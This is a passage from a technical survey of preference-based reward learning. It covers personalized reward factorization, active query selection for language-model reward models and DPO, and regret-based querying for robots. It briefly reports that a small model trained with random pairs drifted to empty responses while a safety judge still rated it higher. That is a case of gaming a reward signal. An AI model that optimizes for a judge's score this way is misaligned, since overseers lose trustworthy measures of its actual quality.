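Learning the features and weights together is harder than fitting a single reward. Doubling the features and halving the weights leaves every reward unchanged, and the training error has many local minima. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues arrange the answers in a matrix with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. They use a singular value decomposition of this matrix to initialize the features and weights, and they penalize large weights to control the scale. On one dataset, using more than six features brought little further improvement when each new user gave 40 answers.

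Their rule for choosing queries resembles optimal design. The program builds a matrix H by adding up P(A)·P(B)·ψψᵀ over the answered queries, where ψ is the difference between the two responses' features, and adding a small constant to the diagonal. This is the factor that Mukherjee and colleagues drop, calculated here from the current estimate of the weights. The uncertainty about a new query is

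√(ψᵀH⁻¹ψ)

Suppose H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty is then 0.32 for responses that differ by one unit in the first feature and 1 for responses that differ by one unit in the second, so the program chooses a query about the second. It calculates the most uncertain direction and has a language model generate two responses that differ along it, instead of searching a pool. Fifteen answers to queries chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 answers to random queries. The same rule can choose queries for the last layer of a general reward model.

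Two other papers use nearly the same reward class. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so with a single feature such as formality, every user has a weight of 1 and therefore the same reward. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) allows negative weights, which can represent someone who dislikes what others like.

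| Method | Answers from each new user | How the program gets the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 10 to 20 | Generates the most uncertain pair |
| Bose and colleagues | About 4 to 50, depending on the dataset | Uses a random sample |
| Barreto and colleagues | 10 to 50 | Uses a random sample |

Barreto and colleagues show why the training data must include who gave each answer. They simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length, and tested the method on 500 new simulated users. With ten answers per user, it predicted about 70% of their choices. Fitting personal weights to features from an ordinary reward model did no better than using one reward for everybody. If half the raters like long responses and half dislike them, the best common reward doesn't depend on length, so training does not favor keeping length as a feature.

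Their theory also favours many raters over many answers per rater. For a fixed reward model, the gap between its average error on the collected answers and its average error in the whole population has a bound whose main term is proportional to

√((W/n + B) / m)

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of answers from each, W is the variance of the error within a rater's answers and B is the variance between raters. If W and B are equal, 10,000 answers from 1,000 raters give a bound almost ten times smaller than 10,000 answers from ten raters. Shenfeld and colleagues' method pulls the other way, because it needs several users to answer the same queries.

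Most of these methods keep a single best estimate of the new user's weights. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) instead use a normal distribution for each user, and report higher accuracy than LoRe and Shenfeld and colleagues' method on three benchmarks. A network turns each answer into a normal distribution, and the program combines these distributions by adding their precisions (one divided by the variance). The combined variance therefore shrinks with every answer, even if the answers contradict each other. A program that used this variance to choose queries could become too confident about an inconsistent user.

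### Simulated users and real ones

Most of the evidence for personal weights comes from simulated users who are designed to differ. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, had language models play 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for short responses. They also tested the features learned from those simulated users on 28 real people. Each person answered 15 queries, then chose 15 times between a response from GPT-4o and a version rewritten for them. The participants preferred the rewritten version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

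The features came from artificial users and still helped real ones, which is encouraging. But the study did not include a version rewritten for the average participant, so some of the improvement may have come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two effects. They write each user's weights as

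wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

where w̄ is common to everyone and δᵤ is personal. On Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's comparisons, this model predicted new answers 3 percentage points better than a general reward model. Setting every δᵤ to zero changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the whole gain came from the common weights. The result was the same for users with more than 200 answers each.

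The team then fitted the common weights on 140 users and personal weights for each of 60 new users, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 of that user's answers. The personal weights never did better than the common ones, and with five answers they were 1.2 points worse. On PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, a user's own weights predicted their answers no better than another random user's weights.

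These results contradict the LoRe paper, in which Bose and colleagues reported 71% accuracy for new PRISM users, using an average of fewer than four answers from each. A common reward reached 61%. According to Eldagla and colleagues, who corresponded with that team, a preprocessing bug affected the paper's accuracies. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy in training but only 61% on new answers, below the general reward model's 64%.

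To check whether the personal weights failed because of the fitting method, Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on artificial preferences, which it recovered well. In one test, adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. But the artificial preferences were linear in the same features that the program used, so the test doesn't show whether those features capture what real people disagree about. The features came from a general reward model, and Barreto and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights with features of that kind. Features learned while distinguishing between users might do better, and so might queries designed to bring out disagreements.

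General models could be somewhat better at predicting individual users' preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on this, the best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain.

### Criteria written in words

Developers can also get features without earlier users by writing a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as accuracy, brevity and warmth. A language model scores each response on each criterion. The scores are the features, and the new person's answers determine the weights. Suppose response A scores (8, 3, 9) and response B scores (8, 9, 4). For a user with weights (0.5, 0.1, 0.2), A's reward is higher by 0.4, so under Bradley-Terry the user picks A 60% of the time. Estimating the weights for ten criteria to a precision of 0.1 takes at least 30 answers, or fewer if most people's weights are similar and the program starts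 from the average weights.

A rubric is easy to read and change. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-written features for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy to the learned ones. But a rubric's scores are only as accurate as the language model that gives them. If the model scores long responses as warmer, the weight on warmth will partly reflect the user's preference about length.

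Asking people to describe their preferences doesn't remove the need for comparisons. PRISM participants each wrote instructions for how a model should respond to them. In tests with language models as judges, Shenfeld and colleagues found that responses following these instructions beat ordinary ones 61.9% of the time. Responses based on weights learned from five comparisons beat ordinary ones 76.7% of the time, and ten comparisons raised this to 80.2%. The experiment did not combine written instructions with learned weights, so it doesn't measure how many comparisons the instructions would save.

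A language model can also try to predict someone's choices directly from a few examples. Barreto and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten answers from a simulated user, and both predicted new answers no better than chance. Newer models may do better, and the simulated users' preferences were unusually arbitrary, covering such things as the number of adverbs.

### Preferences outside the learned features

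Learned features have the same basic limit as hand-made ones. If no combination of the features measures a quality the user cares about, such as humour, no set of weights can represent that preference. Suppose the part of a user's reward that the features capture has a correlation of 0.8 with the full reward. If the reward differences between responses are normally distributed and the user always chooses the response with the higher reward, even perfectly learned weights predict only 80% of the user's choices.

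The gap is also harder to spot. An engineer can read a hand-made list and see that it omits humour, but learned features have no names. They also have no fixed meanings, because the program can mix them without changing any reward. For example, a reward of a + b has weights (1, 1) on the features a and b, and weights (1, 0) on the features a + b and a − b. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label each feature from the responses that scored highest and lowest on it, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal". Such labels help an engineer see what the features cover, but not what they miss.

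Choosing queries by uncertainty makes the problem worse. If the program generates pairs that differ only in the learned features, humour varies only by accident, and the user cannot show that they care about it. Random pairs of ordinary responses, held out from training, are a better check because they can differ in ways the features leave out.

Few experiments test users or tasks that differ much from the training data. Barreto and colleagues came close by using eight or ten existing reward models as the users. They trained the features on all but one and adapted to the last with 50 answers. Their method matched or beat a common reward in most cases. But all these models were trained on human preferences and tended to agree, so the team first removed the comparisons on which nearly all gave the same answer.

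Hejna and Sadigh's test of a running robot was easier because the new target speed, 1.5 metres per second, was in the middle of the range covered by the earlier tasks (ten speeds between 0.25 and 2.75). About 100 answers were enough for their method, while PEBBLE was still far behind after 1,000. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task unlike any of the earlier ones.

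One test with a person shows how earlier tasks can hinder learning a new one. A robot arm can shut a door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE made some progress on this task from human answers. But the pre-trained reward favoured grasping the handle first, which the task didn't require.

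## Query selection for language model reward models

A reward model for text usually starts from a network already trained to predict text from a very large corpus. This network has usable features for topic, tone and often correctness, so the comparisons mainly have to teach it which of these features people want. Even so, developers used nearly 100,000 comparisons to train one system for summarising articles. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person over four years of full-time work.

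A query here consists of a prompt and two responses, and a developer can generate as many responses as they are willing to pay for. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs. Programs choose queries in batches, typically of 32 to 1,000. In most of the experiments below, another model picks the preferred response instead of a person. This lets a team compare many selection rules cheaply, but people may choose differently.

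### The last layer as a linear reward

If the developer freezes the pretrained network, the methods for linear rewards become available again. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use them in a loop:

1. The program runs each prompt and response through the language model once and stores the resulting list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. It trains a small network with three hidden layers on the answers so far, with the embeddings as inputs.
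3. It treats the outputs of the last hidden layer as fixed features and uses them to score the candidate pairs.
4. It collects answers to the best batch, retrains the small network and starts again.

The score in step 3 is based on Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of answers determines the weights. Under Bradley-Terry it is the matrix

I = Σ p(1 − p)·ψψᵀ

where ψ is the difference between two responses' features and p is the current estimate of the probability that the first one wins. As in optimal design, the program looks for the batch with the largest determinant, but this matrix keeps the factor p(1 − p).

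The factor p(1 − p) makes the rule favour pairs with moderate reward gaps. With a single feature of weight 1, the reward gap equals the feature difference ψ, and a pair contributes ψ²·p(1 − p). A gap of 0.5 contributes 0.06. The contribution peaks at 0.44 for a gap of 2.4, where the better response has a 92% predicted probability of winning. A gap of 8 contributes only 0.02, because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

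Checking every possible batch of 500 from 20,000 pairs would take far too long. Shen and colleagues therefore start from the matrix for the whole pool, score each pair by how much the matrix's determinant depends on it, and take the highest-scoring pairs. Because each pair is scored separately, two copies of the same comparison get the same score and can both end up in the batch. The paper also suggests drawing pairs at random in proportion to their scores, which makes such duplicates less likely.

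The team compared eight rules for selecting queries, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models provided the answers to the queries. The tests measured how well each learned reward ranked 500 responses to a new prompt, and how good the top-ranked response was. The Fisher information rule and a variant that also accounts for earlier batches did best and varied least between runs. Both also worked better with smaller batches.

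Every rule improved when the program could compare responses to different prompts. This result may not carry over to people, who could struggle to say whether a recipe is better than tax advice. It may also mean little for reward models that learned only from comparisons within prompts, because their preferences between prompts are partly arbitrary.

The method assumes that the frozen network's embeddings contain what people care about. If a sound proof and one with a subtle mistake have nearly the same embedding, the small network can hardly tell them apart. Fisher information, like any score computed from the features, cannot detect this problem. Retraining the small network in each round changes the features only by recombining what the embedding already contains. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suspect that their method works because the embeddings are already close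 to linear features.

### Copies that are too similar

Gleave and Irving had earlier tried an ensemble without freezing any parameters. They copied a pretrained model with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new random last layer, and trained each copy on its own random half of the answers, which were human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The program picked each query from 16 randomly drawn pairs of summaries and stopped when it had 4,096 answers.

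The team tried choosing the pair on which the copies disagreed most, the pair closest to 50:50, and the pair to which a randomly chosen copy gave the highest reward. None of these clearly beat random querying in five runs.

To measure the ensemble's exact error on every pair, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human answers and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, so disagreement was a poor guide to where the ensemble was wrong. They suspect that the copies in the ensemble were too similar because they all started from the same weights. If so, pretraining and query selection partly conflict. Fine-tuning needs few answers because the weights stay close to their starting point, but this also keeps the copies similar.

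Another possible explanation is that the pairs in the dataset were about equally informative, so no rule could have helped much. A choice of only 16 pairs also leaves little room for improvement. In addition, picking pairs close to 50:50 can, like volume removal, favour pairs on which people really are divided. According to Gleave and Irving, this division varied a lot from pair to pair and was often large enough to mask the uncertainty due to what the model had not yet learned.

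### Many small networks on one large one

Later work uses a single language model and represents uncertainty in a much smaller network on top of it. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) froze Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and trained a family of reward functions on its embeddings. Each function starts out random, and a penalty keeps it close to its starting point, so the functions still differ where there are few answers. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the program picked two. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the person.

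The most successful rule was double Thompson sampling. The program draws a reward function at random and picks the response it scores highest among the 100, then keeps drawing functions until one scores a different response highest. This rule needed far fewer queries than random pairs to reach the same quality. It also beat *infomax*, which picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the reward functions. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax can waste queries on responses already known to be poor. However, their test suited double Thompson sampling because it measured only the quality of the response that the learned reward ranked first, so mistakes about mediocre responses did not affect the result.

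Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger experiment in which the language model also learned. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used 200,000 prompts and a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They placed 100 pairs of small networks on top of the model, which increased the number of parameters by less than 5%. In each pair, one network is random and never changes, and the other learns from the answers. The learning network can offset the random one where there are answers, but the random differences remain elsewhere.

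For each prompt, the current language model wrote 16 responses, and the program used infomax to pick two. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." After each batch of 64 answers, the program updated the language model and the whole reward model, including its large network, so this method doesn't rely on frozen features.

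With fewer than 20,000 answers, the method matched an ordinary procedure that used 200,000. The ordinary procedure collects all its answers about the original model's responses, fits a reward, and only then trains the language model, whereas the method updates the language model as answers arrive. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updates in this way but picks two of the 16 responses at random. It did better than the ordinary procedure but worse than the full method, so the tenfold reduction in answers comes partly from these updates and partly from query selection.

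The paper also predicts a thousandfold saving, in which a million answers would achieve what the ordinary procedure achieves with a billion. The prediction extends a fitted curve to 5,000 times as many answers as the ordinary procedure actually used. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro gave all the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would save if people gave them.

### Pairs with a large gap

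Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. The best-known way to do this is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. It treats the language model itself as a reward model:

R(x, y) = β·log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to response y after prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the probability before training, and β is a constant. If a response has become ten times as probable and β is 0.1, its reward is 0.23. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model until it predicts the answers well. This raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

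*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for selecting response pairs to train both DPO and reward models. Thirty open-weight language models each answered every prompt. An ensemble of small networks on a frozen model estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picked two responses. A large language model then scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the one with the higher average score was marked as preferred.

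The team proposed two rules for selecting pairs of responses with a large difference in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling takes the best response under one randomly drawn reward function and the worst under another. DeltaUCB takes the pair whose gap would be largest if the estimates for both responses were wrong in the direction that widens it. The table shows how much an 8-billion-parameter model improved after training on each rule's pairs. The DPO column is an average over four benchmarks, and the last column is for RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. The team treats differences of less than 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the last column as noise.

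| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gain with DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large Qwen model against a small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new rules gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset and also did well with random pairs.

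The rule in the bottom row did best with DPO, though it used no answers from the judge. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. When two responses differ a lot in quality, the judge's answer is predictable and carries little information. Most of what DPO learns from such a pair probably comes from the texts rather than the answer. The sixfold saving is real, but it doesn't show that each answer taught the model more about what people want. For reward models, the Qwen rule did far worse than random pairs.

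The rule that picks the most uncertain pair may have done badly because Melikidze and colleagues calculate each response's uncertainty separately and then combine the two. Two almost identical responses can then look like an excellent query, even though their rewards certainly differ very little. Infomax, as Asghari and colleagues use it, avoids this problem because every reward function predicts 50:50 for identical responses.

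The method reduces the number of answers needed but not the computing time, since thirty models must respond to every prompt. The team computed all the responses in advance for its experiments and suggests, as a future improvement, choosing which models to run.

### Pairs that are nearly tied

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend the opposite kind of pair. They want the program to predict the better response in every pair in a fixed pool, using as few answers as possible. Their guarantee assumes that the person's reward is a linear function of fixed, known features and that no pair is exactly tied.

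The program keeps a confidence interval for each pair's reward gap. Once the interval no longer includes zero, the program knows which response is better and has no reason to query the pair again. Their simpler rule picks the pair with the largest

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|

A gap of 3 ± 2 gives 2 − 3 = −1, so that pair is settled. A gap of 0.2 ± 0.5 gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the program queries this pair, although its gap estimate is more precise. Active Preference Optimization would choose the first pair because it uses only the width.

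The difference can be large. Suppose there are 100 features and one pair for each, with 99 gaps of 1 and one of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 answers, because it keeps querying all the pairs about equally until it settles the hardest one. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

A second, more complicated algorithm has a more general proven bound. If no gap exceeds 2, the bound's main term is within a factor of 1.2 of a lower limit that holds for any method, but the factor is about 2,750 if gaps reach 10. The algorithm repeats all the queries from its main rounds at the end, because the confidence interval in the proof is valid only for queries that don't depend on earlier answers.

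In their experiments on real text, Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward on frozen Gemma 2 embeddings using human answers from an Anthropic dataset. Over 50 runs, the simpler rule predicted held-out answers better than random querying and four other rules. Optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Choosing the smallest estimated gap started slowly and caught up later. The simpler rule also tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, although its lead over optimal design was small and some confidence intervals included zero.

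A pair with a small estimated gap isn't necessarily a good query. On artificial data, choosing the pair with the smallest estimated gap did much worse than every other rule. The nearly tied pairs in that data all differed in the same direction, so the program learned little about the other directions.

### Can both be right?

DeltaUCB and the rule of Zhao and Jun both use the gap and the uncertainty, but DeltaUCB adds them, while Zhao and Jun subtract the gap from the uncertainty.

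| Estimated gap | Uncertainty | Gap plus uncertainty | Uncertainty minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Both rules give a high score to the pair in the second row, which has a modest estimated gap and high uncertainty. They may therefore choose similar queries early on, when most pairs are uncertain, and different ones as the estimates improve.

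Their different goals explain part of the disagreement. With a reward gap of 0.1, people pick the better response only 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,500 answers to show that this isn't chance. Anyone who needs the right prediction for every pair has to collect that evidence. A language model that learns the wrong preference for this pair loses only 0.1 of reward, so a developer training a policy can usually ignore near-ties. Zhao and Jun leave open how the quality of the reward model affects the language model trained on it.

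But the goals don't explain everything, because DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in the comparison by Melikidze and colleagues. Their pool contained responses from thirty models of very different quality, so pairs with large gaps were easy to find and could be labelled reliably. A reward model can also do well on a benchmark without predicting every close pair in the pool correctly. Neither paper tested the other's rule. Shen and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training reward models on pairs with the largest predicted gap and on pairs with predictions closest to 50:50. Their Fisher information rule, which favours moderate gaps, beat both.

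It also matters whose estimate of the gap the program uses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine a reward model's gap with the gap in the DPO reward of the language model being trained:

score = |reward model's gap| − |language model's gap|

If the reward model's gap is 4 and the language model's is 0.5, the score is 3.5, which indicates a clear preference that the language model has yet to learn. If both gaps are 4, the score is zero, and there is little left to learn. For both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores gave better results than selecting by either gap alone. However, the method selects training data from existing answers, and the reward model has to score every pair first, so it doesn't save any queries.

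*Less is More* (2025) reports that the two kinds of gap are only weakly correlated, so selecting by one gives very different pairs from selecting by the other. Its method gives low priority to a pair if the gap from any source is small, whereas Huang and colleagues prefer pairs for which the language model's gap is small. The two recommendations may be compatible, because *Less is More* taksome of its gaps from small models trained on a sample of the data. Those gaps provide additional estimates of which response is better, but don't measure what the language model in training still has to learn.

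### A test that random querying passed

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested query selection for online DPO. At each step, the language model writes new responses, a judge compares some of them, and the model trains on the results. The experiments used four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and judges ranging from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.

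Their selection rule picks the prompts for which the model is least certain what to write, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the model's own DPO reward. The main measure was the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. On prompts about harmlessness, the team tested three models with four judges. Selected and random pairs each gave the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs did better for all three models, with the largest difference for Qwen3-1.7B (85% to 66%).

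Selection also made each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model about 20.2 times as long, at 180.93 seconds compared with 8.95 seconds for random pairs. That is a long delay when a program gives the answers. It matters less when people do, since the extra 172 seconds are shorter than the five minutes that Gleave and Irving allow for a single comparison.

Selection seemed to make training more stable. The team checked whether the models kept their general abilities by testing them on seven standard benchmarks. On the harmlessness prompts, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points under one judge and 12.4 under another when trained with random pairs, but its scores changed by less than half a point with selected pairs. Each average covers only three runs, and the spread was larger than the loss, so one or two bad runs may account for most of the loss. The team describes the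 effect as much smaller for the stronger models, but with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama 3.2 3B lost 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with selected pairs.

The Gemma-2B results also show why a win rate can mislead. In one example, the model's responses got shorter, and after 500 steps all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge, a reward model built for safety, still rated the trained model higher in more than 70% of comparisons.

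The study's main limitation is that it tested only one selection rule. Unlike most of the others discussed here, this rule doesn't estimate uncertainty about the reward. It instead measures uncertainty about what to write, which the paper calculates from the probability of the whole response. This probability falls with every added word, so prompts that call for long answers look uncertain. The rule then favours pairs on which the model already has a strong preference, which Huang and colleagues advise against. The results are good evidence that this rule isn't worth using for small models, but little evidence about rules based on an ensemble.

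Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because a modern model's own responses are already varied and relevant. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also chose between responses from the model in training, and selecting queries helped them. Their model had 9 billion parameters, so size probably doesn't explain the difference either. Their rule used an explicit estimate of uncertainty, and they trained a separate reward model, which worked better for them than updating the language model directly. Oh and colleagues leave open what would happen with models of 70 billion parameters or more.

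### Querying only what the model can't answer itself

Selection usually leaves most of the pool unused. CoAct, the method in *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), has the language model label part of it. The model answers each question several times. The response with the most common final answer becomes the preferred response, and the one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response. If eight of ten responses give the same final answer, the preferred response has a consistency of 0.8.

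The program sends the least consistent cases to an outside source for checking. It also sends some consistent ones, since a model can make the same mistake every time. It chooses these by looking for questions whose internal representations are far from those of questions the model has answered correctly. The model then trains on the checked pairs and its own confident ones, and generates new questions similar to those it got right.

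Xu and colleagues tested two models on mathematics and physics problems. One model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics started at 23.5%. After four rounds, it reached 34.6% with random selection, 39.4% with the best rule other than CoAct and 43.6% with CoAct. Selecting queries by a rule rather than at random therefore helped even without the model's own labels. CoAct's additional gain comes partly from training on more data, so better queries don't explain all of it.

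Xu and colleagues also derive how much the model's own labels should help. With N checked labels and M of its own, of which a share ε is wrong, training on the checked labels alone leaves a shortfall from the best policy that is at least

√(1 + M(1 − 2ε)² / N)

times as large as with both. For 1,000 checked labels and 4,000 of the model's own with 20% errors, this factor is 1.56. The formula assumes that the errors are random, but a model that consistently makes the same mistake produces many wrong labels pointing in the same direction. The method also relies on questions with a definite final answer. When people ask for a poem or for advice, there is no such answer to count, and agreement between a model's responses would not show that people like them.

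## Saving queries without restricting the reward class

Most of the selection rules described so far try to learn the whole reward function, although a robot only needs to know enough to behave well. A program can save queries by ignoring differences between rewards that don't change behaviour. It can also start from a demonstration, or get more information from each answer, for example by asking for a ranking. None of these methods restricts the rewards the program can represent, but researchers have tested several of them only with linear rewards.

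### Different weights, the same route

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes through a factory. Each route has a penalty equal to its time in minutes plus w for every walkway the robot crosses. The program has to learn w, and the robot then takes the route with the lowest penalty.

| Route | Minutes | Crossings | Cost if w = 0.5 | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 2.5 | Cost if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
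| Direct | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 9 | 16.5 | 24 |
| Middle | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Detour | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The robot takes the middle route for any w between 0.67 and 3, so once the answers have narrowed w to this range, no further answer can change the route. A program that chooses queries by information gain would still ask ones that separate 1 from 2.5, because they are different weights.

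*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) avoids such queries by scoring each pair of candidate weights by how much worse the route would be if the program confused them. The program calculates what the best route for each weight would cost if the other weight were right. Take weights of 0.5 and 4. If w is 4, the direct route costs 24 instead of 12, a ratio of 2. If w is 0.5, the detour costs 12 instead of 6.5, a ratio of 1.85. The total for this pair is 3.85. For weights of 1 and 2.5, the total is 2, the lowest possible, because the middle route is best for both. The program multiplies each total by the posterior probabilities of the two weights and shows the person the two routes from the highest-scoring pair.

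Wilde and colleagues compared the regret rule with information gain on three simulated tasks, all with linear rewards or costs and ten queries. On a driving task with four features, both rules produced equally good driving. When the team added more features, information gain made little progress after the sixth query, while the regret rule had found a nearly optimal trajectory in three quarters of the runs after eight. In the third task, which had 19 weights, a mobile robot had to cross an area with zones the user liked or disliked. Both rules learned the weights equally badly, but the regret rule found the best path in nearly all runs after five queries.

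The queries were also easier to answer, because the two options usually differed a lot in cost. On the four-feature task, simulated users chose the option they really preferred with an average probability of 94%, compared with 84% under information gain.

The rule needs a planner, a program that finds the best behaviour for a given reward. The mobile robot had a fast planner. For driving, the team computed the best trajectories for 200 sampled weight vectors in advance, but its optimiser sometimes failed to find the best trajectory. With a neural network reward, finding the best behaviour usually means training a policy, and the rule would require this for every candidate reward.

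*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the idea to any reward class with a posterior. The program keeps a limited set of policies that could plausibly be the best, and chooses the query that reveals most about the difference in total reward between two of them. If all these policies pick up the same cherry, for example, the cherry's value doesn't affect the difference, so the program doesn't need to learn it. The program still has to find these candidate policies.

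### Choosing what counts as similar

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid the planner. The designer picks a function f that measures how similar two rewards are. The program then looks for the query after which two rewards drawn at random from the posterior would be most similar on average:

score = Σ E[P(q | w)·P(q | w′)·f(w, w′)] / P(q)

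The sum is over the possible answers q, and E is the average over pairs of rewards w and w′ drawn from the current posterior. One set of samples from that posterior is therefore enough to score every query.

Suppose four equally probable rewards remain, where the first two always lead to the same behaviour and so do the last two. Let f be 1 if two rewards lead to the same behaviour and 0 otherwise. A query that separates the first two rewards from the last two gives one bit of information and scores 1. A query that separates the first and third from the second and fourth also gives one bit but scores only 0.5, the same as before the query, because the two behaviours are still equally likely to be right.

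The team tested three versions of f. The first checks whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The second compares the probabilities that two rewards assign to each trajectory in a set being chosen. The third is EPIC, an existing measure of distance between rewards that ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. For the first two, the designer can take the comparisons or trajectories from the environment where the robot will work, even if the queries come from a different one.

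All three experiments involved such a move, and simulated people gave the answers:

- **Artificial data:** the reward was linear in 15 features, and ten of them had a different distribution in the new setting.
- **Feeding robot:** the program asked about one robot arm but had to learn a reward for another. The reward was the negative distance between the spoon and an unknown target position, so it was nonlinear but had very few unknowns.
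- **Reddit comments:** the program asked about comments on veterinary questions and had to judge comments on philosophy. The reward was linear in features such as reading difficulty and sentiment.

The new rule beat information gain in all three experiments, with every version of f tested. But the new rule also used information about the new setting, which information gain did not. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from ignoring irrelevant differences between rewards. Ellis and colleagues leave rewards with many parameters, such as deep networks, to future work.

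### Comparing everything with the current best

Bıyık and colleagues adapted their Gaussian process method to the case where only the best trajectory matters. One option in every query is the trajectory with the highest predicted reward so far, and the program chooses the other by information gain. With 1,000 stored trajectories, the program scores about 1,000 possible queries instead of 499,500. Choosing a query takes 0.12 seconds, compared with about 83 seconds for the full method.

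The experiments compared both methods on Driver, Tosser and Swimmer, with 50 runs per task and up to 200 queries. Performance was measured by regret, here the difference in true reward between the best trajectory and the one each method estimated to be best. On Driver, the faster variant had the lowest regret at first, but the full method overtook it. On Swimmer, the variant stayed ahead for all 200 queries, and on Tosser the two were about equal. The variant was poor at predicting comparisons in general because it concentrates on finding the best trajectory. The true rewards came from the same Gaussian process that both methods assumed, so the experiments did not test either method with a wrong model.

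Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the variant fell behind on Driver because it may not explore regions where it wrongly predicts low reward. Suppose the trajectory that is actually best has a predicted reward 3 below that of the current favourite, with a noise σ of 1 and a variance of 1 for the gap between them. By the corrected formula for information gain, comparing the two would yield only 0.05 bits, because the answer is already fairly predictable. Comparing the underrated trajectory with another that has the same predicted reward would yield 0.17 bits if the variance were the same. The full method can choose that query, but the variant never compares two trajectories that both have low predicted rewards, so it may take a long time to correct its error.

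Poor options can also become relevant when the robot's surroundings change. Wilde and colleagues tested whether a good path in one scenario meant a good path in others. It usually did in the four-feature driving task, where the errors had a correlation of 0.92. For the mobile robot, the errors were uncorrelated because the zones on one route give little information about the zones on another. A program that asks only about the current route may therefore need new queries for the next one.

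### Choosing between reward functions

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask about poor options for this reason in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, a designer named Alice writes a reward function for a program that buys flights. She adjusts it until the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, from a training list. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one from that list. Given a new list, the program buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

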